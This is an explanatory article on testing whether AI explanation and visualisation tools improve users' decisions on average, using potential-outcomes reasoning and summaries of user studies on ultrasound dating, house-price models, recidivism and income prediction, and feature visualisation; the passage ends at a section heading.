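# Testing whether explanation and visualisation tools improve outcomes on average

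## What it means for a tool to help on average

Explanation tools show a user why an AI model produced a particular output, or what the parts inside the model represent. Developers build them because most modern models compute their answers from millions or billions of numbers, and a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. Some tools print a short reason beside a prediction. Others, usually called visualisation tools, draw a picture of what happens inside the model. The users may be doctors, loan officers, engineers or other AI systems.

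*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the printed or pictured reason from obstetrics. The researchers adapted a model that estimates from an ultrasound image how far a pregnancy has advanced. The model compares parts of the new scan with parts of scans from its training data, and the clinician sees the matching images along with heatmaps. The reason given is roughly "this looks like a 30-week foetus because it resembles an earlier 30-week foetus".

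One visualisation tool is the attribution graph, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The graph's nodes represent features, which are patterns of internal activity that often match a recognisable concept, and its edges represent the influence of one feature on another. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin, and the graph shows "Dallas" leading to "Texas", which combines with "capital" to lead to "Austin". The graph describes a more readable stand-in for the model, so the researchers also tested this path on the model itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered Sacramento.

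### Two claims about a tool

A developer who says that an explanation or visualisation tool helps its users may mean either of two things. To state both precisely, let Yᵢ(1) be the outcome that user i would reach on some task with the tool, and Yᵢ(0) the outcome the same user would reach on the same task without it. The outcome might be 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, or an amount of money saved; higher is always better. Statisticians call Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) potential outcomes.

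The single-user claim is that for some user i,

Yᵢ(1) > Yᵢ(0).

The average claim is that

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] > 0,

where E stands for the mean over a named population of users and tasks. If the average claim is true, at least one user must have gained, so the single-user claim is true as well. The reverse does not hold.

*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by Hernán and Robins, lists three things needed to define an average effect: an outcome, two actions to compare, and a well-defined population. The notation also relies on two assumptions. The first is that there is a single version of the tool. A dashboard with an hour of training and the same dashboard without training are two treatments, and they may have different effects. The second is that one user's result does not depend on whether somebody else has the tool, which would fail in an office where analysts share their findings.

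A single-case demonstration often fails to establish even that the tool helped that one user. It shows Yᵢ(1), the good result the user reached with the tool, but not Yᵢ(0), the result the same user would have reached without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes on the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect on that unit, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. An engineer who found a fault with the help of a heatmap might have found it anyway by looking at the wrong predictions one by one.

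Sometimes we can reasonably claim to know what happens both with and without an intervention. Holland gives the example of someone who flicks a light switch and sees the lamp come on, when the room was dark a moment earlier and nothing else changed. A demonstration of a tool can come close to that. If an engineer hunted a fault for a month and then found it within an hour of opening the tool, the month of failure is fair evidence that another hour without the tool would have failed too. The comparison is easier with an AI agent, because an experimenter can restart it from the same state with the tool removed. But the demonstration has to include a record of what happened without the tool, and usually it includes only the success.

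Lindsey and colleagues are unusually open about how they chose their examples. They got satisfying insight from attribution graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, they present the successes, and they call the selection a biased sample. They also describe the examples as "existence proofs", meaning proofs that a mechanism exists inside the model. The Sacramento experiment is good evidence for that, but it has no bearing on whether a researcher with the graph predicts the model's behaviour better than one who only varies the prompt. People disagree about whether enough such successes could make up for the missing comparison.

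### Ten users and an average of zero

Suppose the single-user claim is true and could be proved. To see how much would follow for the average, imagine ten users who each look for a fault in a model, scoring 1 for finding it and 0 for missing it. The table gives both potential outcomes for each user, with and without the tool, which no real study could do.

| Users | Without the tool | With the tool | Effect on each |
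|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (rescued) | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 and 4 (misled) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5, 6 and 7 (succeed either way) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, 9 and 10 (fail either way) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the ten users find the fault without the tool (users 3 to 7), and five find it with the tool (users 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7). The tool helps users 1 and 2 but harms users 3 and 4, so its average effect is (2 − 2)/10 = 0. A showcase built on user 1 would still be honest, because user 1 would have missed the fault without the tool.

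The developer can't see the table, though, and only knows who succeeded with the tool. Three of those five people would have succeeded anyway, so a success picked at random has a two-in-five chance of being due to the tool. The harm is even harder to notice, because users 3 and 4, who would have succeeded without the tool, look just like users 8, 9 and 10, who would have failed either way.

*Causal Inference* has a larger version of the same table, with heart transplants for the twenty members of Zeus's family. The transplant saves six of them, kills six and makes no difference to the other eight, and ten of the twenty die whether everyone gets a new heart or nobody does. An average effect of zero is therefore a weaker claim than the sharp null hypothesis, the book's term for the claim that the treatment has no effect on anyone.

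A tool's average effect depends on who uses it. If the five users who would fail unaided are novices and the five who would succeed are experts, the tool raises the novices' success rate from 0 in 5 to 2 in 5, an effect of +0.4, and lowers the experts' from 5 in 5 to 3 in 5, an effect of −0.4. The overall average of zero is a poor guide both for a firm that employs mostly novices, which should buy the tool, and for a firm full of experts, which should not. Holland argues more generally that when effects vary a lot, the mean may be irrelevant to a particular person, however carefully it is estimated.

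### Random assignment

Each user supplies only one of the two outcomes, but the average effect is also a difference between two means, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], so a study can estimate each mean from different people or different occasions. The important choice is how the study decides who gets the tool.

Letting people choose can go badly wrong. Suppose that in the toy example the five experts take up the tool and the five novices don't bother. Three of the five experts find the fault, none of the novices do, and the tool appears to add 0.6 to the success rate. In fact it lowered the experts' own rate by 0.4. The apparent effect has two parts, the effect on those who took the tool up and the gap that existed between the groups beforehand:

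0.6 = −0.4 + 1.0.

Random assignment removes the second part in expectation. A coin flip is independent of skill, motivation and everything else about the person, including their potential outcomes. Each group therefore represents the whole population, and the difference between the group means is an unbiased estimate of the average effect.

A randomised experiment gives the correct average effect only in expectation, so a single experiment can be far off. If an experimenter splits the ten users into two groups of five at random, the tool group might happen to be users 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, all of whom succeed, while only two users in the other group do. The estimated effect would then be +0.6, although the tool's average effect is zero. Swapping the groups would give −0.6. The errors cancel over all 252 possible splits, but an experimenter sees only one, which is why the number of participants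 matters so much.

The design so far is between-subjects: each participant works in a single arm, with the tool or without it. In a within-subjects design, each participant works in several arms, so the results can be compared within the same person, which removes differences between people from the comparison. This requires further assumptions. *Causal Inference* lists three for an experiment that observes the same individual under two treatments in turn: the earlier treatment must not affect the later result, and neither the treatment effect nor the result without treatment may change over time. All three can easily fail when people use explanation tools. People get better with practice, they get tired, and after reading a model's explanations they may remember how the model behaves even when the explanations are no longer shown. Randomising the order of the arms spreads practice and fatigue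 evenly between them, but it doesn't undo what people remember.

In a within-subjects ultrasound study by Nicolson and colleagues, nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 images in each of three stages: alone, then with the model's estimate, then with the estimate and an explanation. Their mean error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 and then to 14.3. The first drop was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the further drop with explanations was not (p = 0.6). Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice could account for some of the improvement. Nicolson and colleagues also compared the stages with a test meant for separate groups of people, which loses much of the precision gained by measuring the same people repeatedly.

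Some of the ten clinicians did worse with explanations than without them, as in the toy example. Those who later said the explanations had helped tended to have improved. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit, but ten people is a very small group for finding predictors, and part of each person's change will be noise.

### Choosing the baseline

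Holland insists that "A causes B" almost always means that A causes B compared with some other condition, even if that condition is only the absence of A. Studies of explanation tools mostly use one of four baselines for this comparison, and the meaning of a positive result depends on which one they use.

- The person alone. If the tool's users do better than unaided people, the whole package has value, but the gain could come from the AI's advice, from the explanation, or from both.
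- The AI alone. This comparison tests whether the person adds anything to the model. A team can beat the unaided person comfortably and still do worse than the model would have done by itself.
- The person with the AI's advice and no explanation. Only the explanation differs between the arms, so this is the comparison that isolates it.
- The person with a simpler aid, such as a confidence score or a few similar past cases. A tool that took months to build ought to beat something that took an afternoon.

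The ultrasound numbers come out very differently depending on which of these one picks. Against clinicians working alone, the model with explanations cut the error by 9.2 days. Against clinicians who saw only the model's estimate it cut the error by 1.4 days, which could be chance. And the model working alone had an error of 9.4 days, so the clinicians with explanations were 4.9 days worse than the model they were consulting. (Estimating age by eye from an image is not something sonographers train for, which probably widened that last gap.)

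A clean way to separate the effect of advice from the effect of explanation is to run a study with three arms. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) did this with two prediction tasks. In one, participants read a short description of a criminal defendant and judged whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. In the other, they read census data about a person and judged whether that person's income was above or below a threshold. Each task had two possible answers, each correct half the time, so guessing would score 50%.

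| Arm | Description of the person | AI's prediction | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | yes | no | no |
| AI | yes | yes | no |
| AI with explanation | yes | yes | yes |

The explanation was an "anchor", a rule naming a few facts about the case that are enough to determine the model's prediction, whatever the other facts are. Alufaisan and colleagues recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and assigned 50 to each combination of task and arm. Participants did 10 practice cases and then 50 that counted, and were told after each case whether their answer was right. The AI's predictions were correct about 84% of the time on income and 69% on reoffending.

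On the income task, people who saw the AI's prediction were more accurate than people who didn't (p < 0.01), and so were people who saw both the prediction and the explanation (p < 0.001). The two groups with AI help did not differ significantly (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, none of the three groups differed significantly. People without AI help scored 63.7% on that task, not far below the AI, so there was little to gain from following it. Explanations also did not make people better at telling the AI's right predictions from its wrong ones. Only 14 of the 200 people who had AI help were more accurate than the AI itself, and 10 of them were in the reoffending task without explanations.

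Without the middle arm, the income result would look like a success for explanations, because people who had them beat the control group by a convincing margin. Alufaisan and colleagues point this out and call the conclusion "reasonable but flawed". The total gain over the control group is the gain from the advice plus the further gain from the explanation, and a two-arm study cannot separate the two.

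Their own null result also calls for caution. They argue that low statistical power does not explain it, but they chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so the study could have missed a small benefit from explanations. The participants were also laypeople with no professional stake in the answer, doing a task that took about 18 minutes.

### Who the users are and what they do

The vocabulary for sorting such studies comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers judged interpretability largely by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed dividing evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

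Application-grounded evaluation tests real users on the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors might diagnose patients, with the quality of their diagnoses as the outcome. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human would have helped the same users. Human-grounded evaluation uses people, often laypeople, on a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations or predict what the model will do on a given input, which researchers now call simulatability. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. It uses a formal property, such as sparsity (how few elements the explanation uses), as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

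Alufaisan and colleagues classify their experiment as human-grounded, with real data and simplified decisions. The ultrasound study is closer to an application-grounded evaluation, although the clinicians were still working outside their normal routine.

This division is separate from the choice of baseline. If a hospital gave an explanation tool to real doctors with real patients and recorded excellent diagnoses, it still could not estimate the tool's average effect without a comparison group. A functionally-grounded evaluation has a more basic limit because it has no users, so there is no Yᵢ to measure.

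Few papers on explainable AI report evaluations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched a large database for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had wording in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and a reading of those showed that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had actually run one. The true share is almost certainly higher. They searched for phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but omitted "user study", and they would have missed the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, whose abstract contains none of the phrases. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which Suh and colleagues cite, found that one in five evaluated with users and one in three relied on anecdotal evidence alone. Many of the 128 studies were also limited. Some asked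 participants little more than whether they found the output explainable, which measures their opinion of the tool but not whether they did better work with it.

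## House prices: understanding a model and deciding well

Asking users what they think of a tool is easy, and so is testing whether they understand the model behind it. Researchers use both as proxy measures, hoping that people who like an explanation, or who understand a model better because of it, will also make better decisions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. They measured understanding and decisions in the same people, so we can see whether the two improve together.

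### The design

Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a model. They saw eight facts about each apartment, including its square footage, its number of bathrooms and its distance from the subway. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its smaller version had only two inputs:

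price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

A larger version used all eight facts. Each participant worked with one version and either saw its weights or saw nothing of how it worked. This made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. The researchers picked ordinary apartments for which the two versions' predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. All four groups therefore got the same advice on these apartments, and only the presentation differed. The two groups with hidden weights serve as the baseline because they got advice without an explanation.

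Participants first practised on ten apartments and learned the true price after each guess. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The first ten were ordinary, but the last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high.

Write m for the model's prediction, g for the participant's guess at that prediction, and e for the participant's own estimate of the price. The three outcomes were:

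- Predicting the model: |m − g|, where smaller is better. This measures simulatability.
- Following the model when that is beneficial: |m − e| on the ten ordinary apartments. Smaller is better here too, because the model was more accurate than the people using it.
- Catching the model's large mistakes: |m − e| on the two odd apartments, where larger is better.

The researchers pre-registered their hypotheses before collecting any data. They predicted that people would find the two-input model with visible weights the easiest to simulate, and would follow it more closely than the eight-input model with hidden weights. For large mistakes, they predicted only that the arms would differ, though they suspected that visible weights would help.

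| Experiment | Participants | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | The design above |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, close to typical US prices |
| 3 | 1,000 | People priced every apartment before they met the model |
| 4 | 800 | No guessing at the model's prediction; half the people got a warning about odd apartments |

### What happened to each outcome

The next table gives the average results of the first experiment on the ten ordinary apartments, in thousands of dollars.

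| Arm | Error in predicting the model | Distance from the model's prediction | Error in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | 132 | 155 | 233 |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | – | – | 331 |

The results supported the first hypothesis. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were much better at predicting its output than everyone else (p < 0.001). But with eight inputs, the people who saw the weights were the worst at predicting the output, presumably because few of them could add up eight terms in their heads.

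Contrary to the second hypothesis, people did not follow the visible two-input model more closely than the hidden eight-input model. Their estimates differed from the model's by an average of $155,000 with the visible model and $151,000 with the hidden one (p = 0.5). The reported statistics imply a margin of error of roughly $14,000 on the difference between those figures, so any benefit the experiment missed is probably small.

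Having a model cut the average error in people's price estimates by almost $100,000, but how the model was presented hardly mattered. The largest gap in price error between any two of the four arms was $16,000, or about 1% of the average price, while the largest gap in error when predicting the model's output was $129,000. People would have done better by copying the predictions they were shown, which were off by about $165,000 on average, based on the sale prices that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list.

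The result for large mistakes surprised the researchers. One of the odd apartments had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet, and the model predicted a price of $1.5 million. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it has no true price, but nobody should expect it to sell for that much. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its prediction than people who didn't (p = 0.003).

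The other odd apartment was real, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and it sold for $649,000. The model's two versions valued it at $1.1 million and $1.2 million. The distance between people's estimates and the model's did not differ significantly across the four arms, but people who saw the weights gave estimates further from the true price (p < 0.001). People with no model estimated this apartment's price more accurately than people with one.

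The second experiment gave much the same results at a tenth of the prices. The third used another measure of following, the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |m − first estimate|.

Weight of advice is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its figure. The average was 0.64 for the visible two-input model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-input model. The researchers had pre-registered this comparison, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.205). But in an appendix analysis across both versions of the model, people who saw the model's weights followed its advice more than people who did not (p = 0.001). In the first experiment, though, people who saw the weights strayed further from the model on ordinary apartments (p = 0.016), so the direction of the effect was not consistent across experiments.

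### Why understanding did not help

Predicting the model's output and judging the price take different knowledge. Anyone who knows the two-input formula can work out that it gives $1,516,000 for the three-bathroom apartment. To see that this is wrong, they also have to notice the strange layout and realise that a third bathroom adds little to a small one-bedroom home. The formula contains a clue, since it adds $350,000 for every bathroom whatever the apartment's size, and the researchers used this to design a case the model would overprice. Seeing the weights can therefore help someone who is looking for flaws, but the participants were laypeople pricing one apartment after another for a flat fee of $2.50.

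This explains the lack of a benefit but not the harm, for which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is information overload, in which having more numbers on the screen makes people less likely to notice an odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in view. Participants could see their guess at the model's prediction while they priced the apartment, and people who understood the model had guessed high. In the third experiment, people priced all twelve apartments before they saw the model, and the harm from visible weights disappeared, which fits both causes.

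The fourth experiment tested this account. It used only the two-input model and dropped the guessing step, which removed that anchor. For the odd apartments, half the participants also saw a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account. Without the message, people who saw the weights priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for people who did not (p < 0.001). With the message, both groups averaged $1.27 million. The results were similar for an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

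Anchoring on one's own guess cannot fully explain the harm, because the harm persisted without it. The message had the effect we'd expect from overload, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a hint that strong might hide any difference between the groups, whatever caused it. Two weights and a constant are also not much information to be overloaded by. People may instead find a total more convincing when they see it worked out. The researchers did not record what participants looked at or how they reasoned, and they say only that overload "seemingly" explains the result. In favour of overload, the group shown the most numbers, who saw the eight-input model with visible weights, had the largest price errors in both of the first two experiments, although the researchers only looked for this pattern afterwards.

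### Simulatability before and after an explanation

The house-price experiments compared simulatability between groups. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measured it in the same people before and after they saw explanations. They tested 32 undergraduates in person on two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

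The study used two tests of how well students could predict a model's output. In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted the new cases again. In counterfactual simulation, students saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of that input. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the original output. Researchers have since asked the same kind of question about language models and edited prompts.

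Hase and Bansal fixed several flaws in earlier tests. In the forward test, students had to predict the model's output on different examples from the ones they had seen explained, because an explanation often reveals the output. The model was right on only half the cases, so students could not score well just by giving the correct answer. They also had to answer every item, so a method could not seem effective by covering only a few easy cases.

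Two of the five kinds of explanation each produced one clear gain. LIME, a feature attribution method that lists the inputs that pushed a prediction up or down, raised accuracy on the income data by 11.25 percentage points (p = 0.014), from about 71%. Explanations that showed a similar example from the model's training data raised accuracy on the counterfactual test by 9.53 points (p = 0.032), from about 63%. The other estimates ranged from −2.6 to +7.4 points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

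Even the two gains are uncertain, because the results include twenty such comparisons, and about one would fall below p = 0.05 by chance even if no explanation worked. Nobody took the second round without explanations, so part of any gain could come from seeing the same material twice. The margins of error were around ten points, so the experiment could also have missed moderate benefits.

The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the model had produced its output, but these ratings did not predict success. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

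### Fat on a plate: the proxy task and the real one

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a proxy task with the real decision. Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals, and the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time, and its answers were explained with either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

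In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time with either explanation, but they trusted the AI with the photographs more, and 62% said they would rather use it. In the real task, another 102 people decided about the fat themselves. This group trusted the AI with the ingredient lists more, and 63% preferred it.

Yet the AI's mistakes misled people more often when they saw ingredient lists. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with ingredient lists (p = 0.01). When it was right, the scores were 78% and 81%. A designer using either proxy would have missed this difference. The proxy task showed no gap in accuracy, and in the real task people rated the ingredient lists more favourably even though they relied too heavily on the AI when using them.

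How much the choice of explanation matters in practice depends on how often the AI errs. At the 25% error rate in this experiment, photographs had an overall advantage of only about one and a half points, which was not significant. If the AI were wrong half the time and people behaved the same way, the advantage would be six points.

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference between the tasks comes from effort. People must study the AI's explanation to predict what the AI will do, but they can just glance at it when judging a meal. In a small follow-up consistent with this idea, eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them attend more closely. Eight of them preferred the photographs, like the people in the proxy task.

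The experiment also offers some evidence for explanations. People scored 46% without AI, 68% with its recommendation and 74% with an explanation as well. The improvement from adding explanations was significant (p = 0.02), unlike in the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues. But only 19 people had recommendations without explanations, and the analysis treated each of their 24 answers as independent, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is. The researchers report that a repeat of both experiments gave the same main results. Even with explanations, people were about as accurate as the AI alone.

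### Explanations with nothing in them

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested whether people are less satisfied with empty explanations, as they should be if satisfaction reflects an explanation's value. They used "placebic" explanations, which sound like reasons but add no information. The task was to choose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, given facts such as their expected lifespan. A placebic explanation might be that filing at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run. An "actionable" one would be that the person will live long, so they should file late to get larger monthly payments.

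The researchers assigned 63 people to each of three arms, which received no explanations, placebic explanations or actionable explanations. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each, along with any explanation their arm received. They then did ten test cases without explanations, so the experiment measured what people had learned, not how well they decided while using the tool.

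| Explanation during practice | Average test error, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Placebic | 3.05 |
| Actionable | 2.52 |

Actionable explanations clearly beat placebic ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over no explanation was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.073), although it was significant when the researchers scored people by the bonus they earned for accuracy (p = 0.036). Comparing against a placebic arm shows whether the content of an explanation matters or just its presence. It can't replace the arm with no explanation, because an empty message might distract people and make the real explanation look better than it is.

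Satisfaction with the AI was almost identical in the placebic and actionable arms (p = 0.84). Ratings of the practice session and of how much the explanations had helped were slightly higher in the actionable arm, but not significantly. People who were more satisfied with their practice made smaller errors on the test (correlation −0.39). However, they gave these ratings after the test, where they had seen their error on every answer, so they may well have been reporting how the test had gone. Such ratings can help identify people who struggled without showing which explanation was better.

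### What the proxies are still good for

Sometimes simulatability, the ability to predict a model's output, is itself the goal. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention field workers, who need to know what result a decision rule will give. Auditors similarly need to predict where a model will fail, and some researchers test whether people can predict the activity of single units in a network. But as a test of a decision aid, simulatability can mislead, whether it is high or low. The group that best predicted its pricing model's output priced apartments no better than the group that saw the eight-input model with hidden weights, which predicted poorly.

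A proxy task can still be useful early in development, for instance to check whether people can read an explanation when they have to. Its ranking of two explanations may not hold for real decisions, so a designer has to repeat the comparison with real decisions.

Trust ratings are informative when compared with a record of when the AI was right. High trust in an AI that often errs is a warning sign, and so is low trust in a reliable one. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using trust and preference to complement, not replace, measures of performance.

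Preference and satisfaction may also help predict whether people will use a tool voluntarily. In the house-price experiment, whether people used a model could matter more than how it was presented, because having any model cut the average error by almost $100,000, while the difference between the best and worst presentations was only $16,000. If people are more willing to use a simple model when they can see its workings, showing the workings could improve average results among everyone offered the model, even though it did not improve accuracy among those who already had it. To test this, an experiment would have to let people decline the model and include the results of those who did.

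## Feature visualisation: synthetic pictures against ordinary photographs

An image-recognition network contains thousands of units, each of which computes one number, its activation, from the image the network receives. Researchers who want to understand the network often begin by asking what makes a particular unit's activation high. Simulatability is close to the real goal here, because anyone who knows what a unit detects should be able to predict which images will activate it. Feature visualisation, a popular aid for this work, gives the researcher a synthetic picture for each unit. The main alternative is much simpler and uses a few ordinary photographs that activate the unit strongly.

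### How researchers make the pictures

Most experiments have tested the method that Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert published in 2017. In outline, it works like this:

1. Choose a unit and start from an image of random noise.
2. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the unit's activation.
3. Change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation.
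4. Repeat until the activation is very high.

Without further constraints, this procedure tends to end in an image that still looks like noise to a person. Researchers therefore add a regulariser, which penalises images that look unnatural. If a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, the procedure searches for

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)],

where R(x) is the penalty and λ sets how much it counts. R(x) might be large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, for example. Researchers also shift, rotate and rescale the image along the way, so that the result doesn't depend on a fragile pattern that a small movement would destroy. The method is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once.

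Suppose every photograph that strongly activates some unit contains a dog's face. The unit might detect the whole face or only the eyes, and we can't tell which from the photographs, because dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces. But the optimisation can produce eyes without a face if eyes alone raise the activation. A picture full of disembodied eyes therefore seems to isolate the cause of the unit's response, and many researchers interpret such pictures that way.

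Synthetic pictures were open to doubt from early on. Some of their natural appearance comes from the researcher's choice of regulariser and not from the network. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still makes this complaint about hand-designed regularisers. Each picture shows only what activates the unit most, and a unit may respond to quite different things at 70% of its maximum. Published pictures were also often hand-picked.

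### Photographs as the baseline

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the pictures help people predict what a unit will do. The experiments used Inception V1, the network on which Olah and colleagues had developed the method. This network had learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

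In each trial, the participant saw two photographs in the middle of the screen, one that activated the unit strongly and one that activated it weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. Nine reference images with very high activation appeared on one side of the screen and nine with very low activation on the other. The references were synthetic pictures in some blocks of trials and photographs in others, and a third kind of block had no references. Ten people who knew something about such networks worked through 45 units in each condition. They were told the right answer after every trial.

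With no reference images, people scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. They scored 82% (±4 points) with synthetic pictures and 92% (±2 points) with photographs, where the margins are two standard errors. People were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right.

Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs as a simple baseline and did not expect them to outperform the synthetic pictures. If they had compared the synthetic pictures only with no help, they would have found a gain of about thirty points and could have called feature visualisation a clear success. The gain is real, but photographs gave a larger one, with an error rate of 8% compared with 18% for the synthetic pictures. A researcher can select the photographs by running a collection through the network and sorting it by activation, without optimisation or a regulariser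 to tune.

One objection is that the photographs had an unfair advantage, because the participants were also tested on photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images, so a good explanation should help with those. This seems right for predicting the network's ordinary behaviour. But the task doesn't test the claim that synthetic pictures isolate what causes a unit to respond. A participant who sees dogs in all nine reference photographs can correctly pick the query photograph with a dog in it without knowing whether the unit detects the eyes or the face.

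A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 units, confirmed the main result. The ten experts did no better than the thirteen laypeople (p = 0.44). With one strongly activating reference image, people scored 73% when it was a photograph and 64% when it was a synthetic picture. With all eighteen references, they scored 91% with photographs and 72% with synthetic pictures.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

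The same group then designed a task in which synthetic pictures should have the advantage. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021), participants saw a photograph that strongly activated a unit, along with two copies of it, each with a square patch covering a different part. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible, and the other left it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that the unit detects eyes can do this, but knowing only that it has something to do with dogs may not be enough.

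The experiment had 323 crowdworkers and over 12,000 trials. Each person worked in only one of five arms:

- synthetic pictures
- photographs
- a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic pictures
- photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch
- no reference images

After quality checks, the analysis covered 7,350 trials, including 2,100 that two of the researchers did themselves as an expert comparison.

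| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs (2020) | Choosing between two covered copies (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| None | near 50% | 60% |
| Synthetic pictures | 82% | 67% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

The crowdworkers' scores with the mixed and blurred references were also between 66% and 67%. They scored higher with any kind of reference image than with none, but no kind was clearly better than another. The two researchers, who knew the task very well, scored only one to six points higher than the crowdworkers.

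People without reference images did better than chance because some answers can be guessed. Zimmermann and colleagues found that always choosing the copy in which the photograph's main object stayed visible was right 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose patch covered the plainer area. People shown synthetic pictures scored seven points higher than people shown none, and about four points higher than either of these rules, which ignore the unit. The seven-point gap may slightly overstate the benefit, because only the four arms with reference images required people to get a whole block of practice trials right before continuing. That requirement could have removed weaker participants from those four arms only.

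The photographs also lost their lead, which suggests that much of their advantage in the first task came from letting people match one photograph with another. But synthetic pictures did no better than the photographs, even on the question where people had expected synthetic pictures to help most. The square patches had a fixed size and often hid more or less than the part that mattered, which limited how well anyone could have done. People tended to score higher when the two patches had very different effects on the activation.

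### Larger and newer networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used nine networks to test whether networks later than Inception V1, which dates from 2014, are easier to interpret. They might be, because a larger network can give each feature its own unit instead of packing several into one, and networks that learn from more data make decisions more like people's. The nine networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million.

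The researchers repeated the task of choosing between two photographs, this time with 767 randomly drawn units. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored about 80% on every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), and the latest designs looked slightly worse. Networks that classified images more accurately were no easier to interpret.

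Photographs were again more useful than synthetic pictures for every network tested. Earlier work had suggested that synthetic pictures would be clearer for networks trained to resist adversarial changes, which are tiny alterations that cause a network to misclassify an image. People did score substantially higher with synthetic pictures on a network trained this way than on its ordinary version, but photographs were still far more useful.

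### Better pictures: the MACO reply

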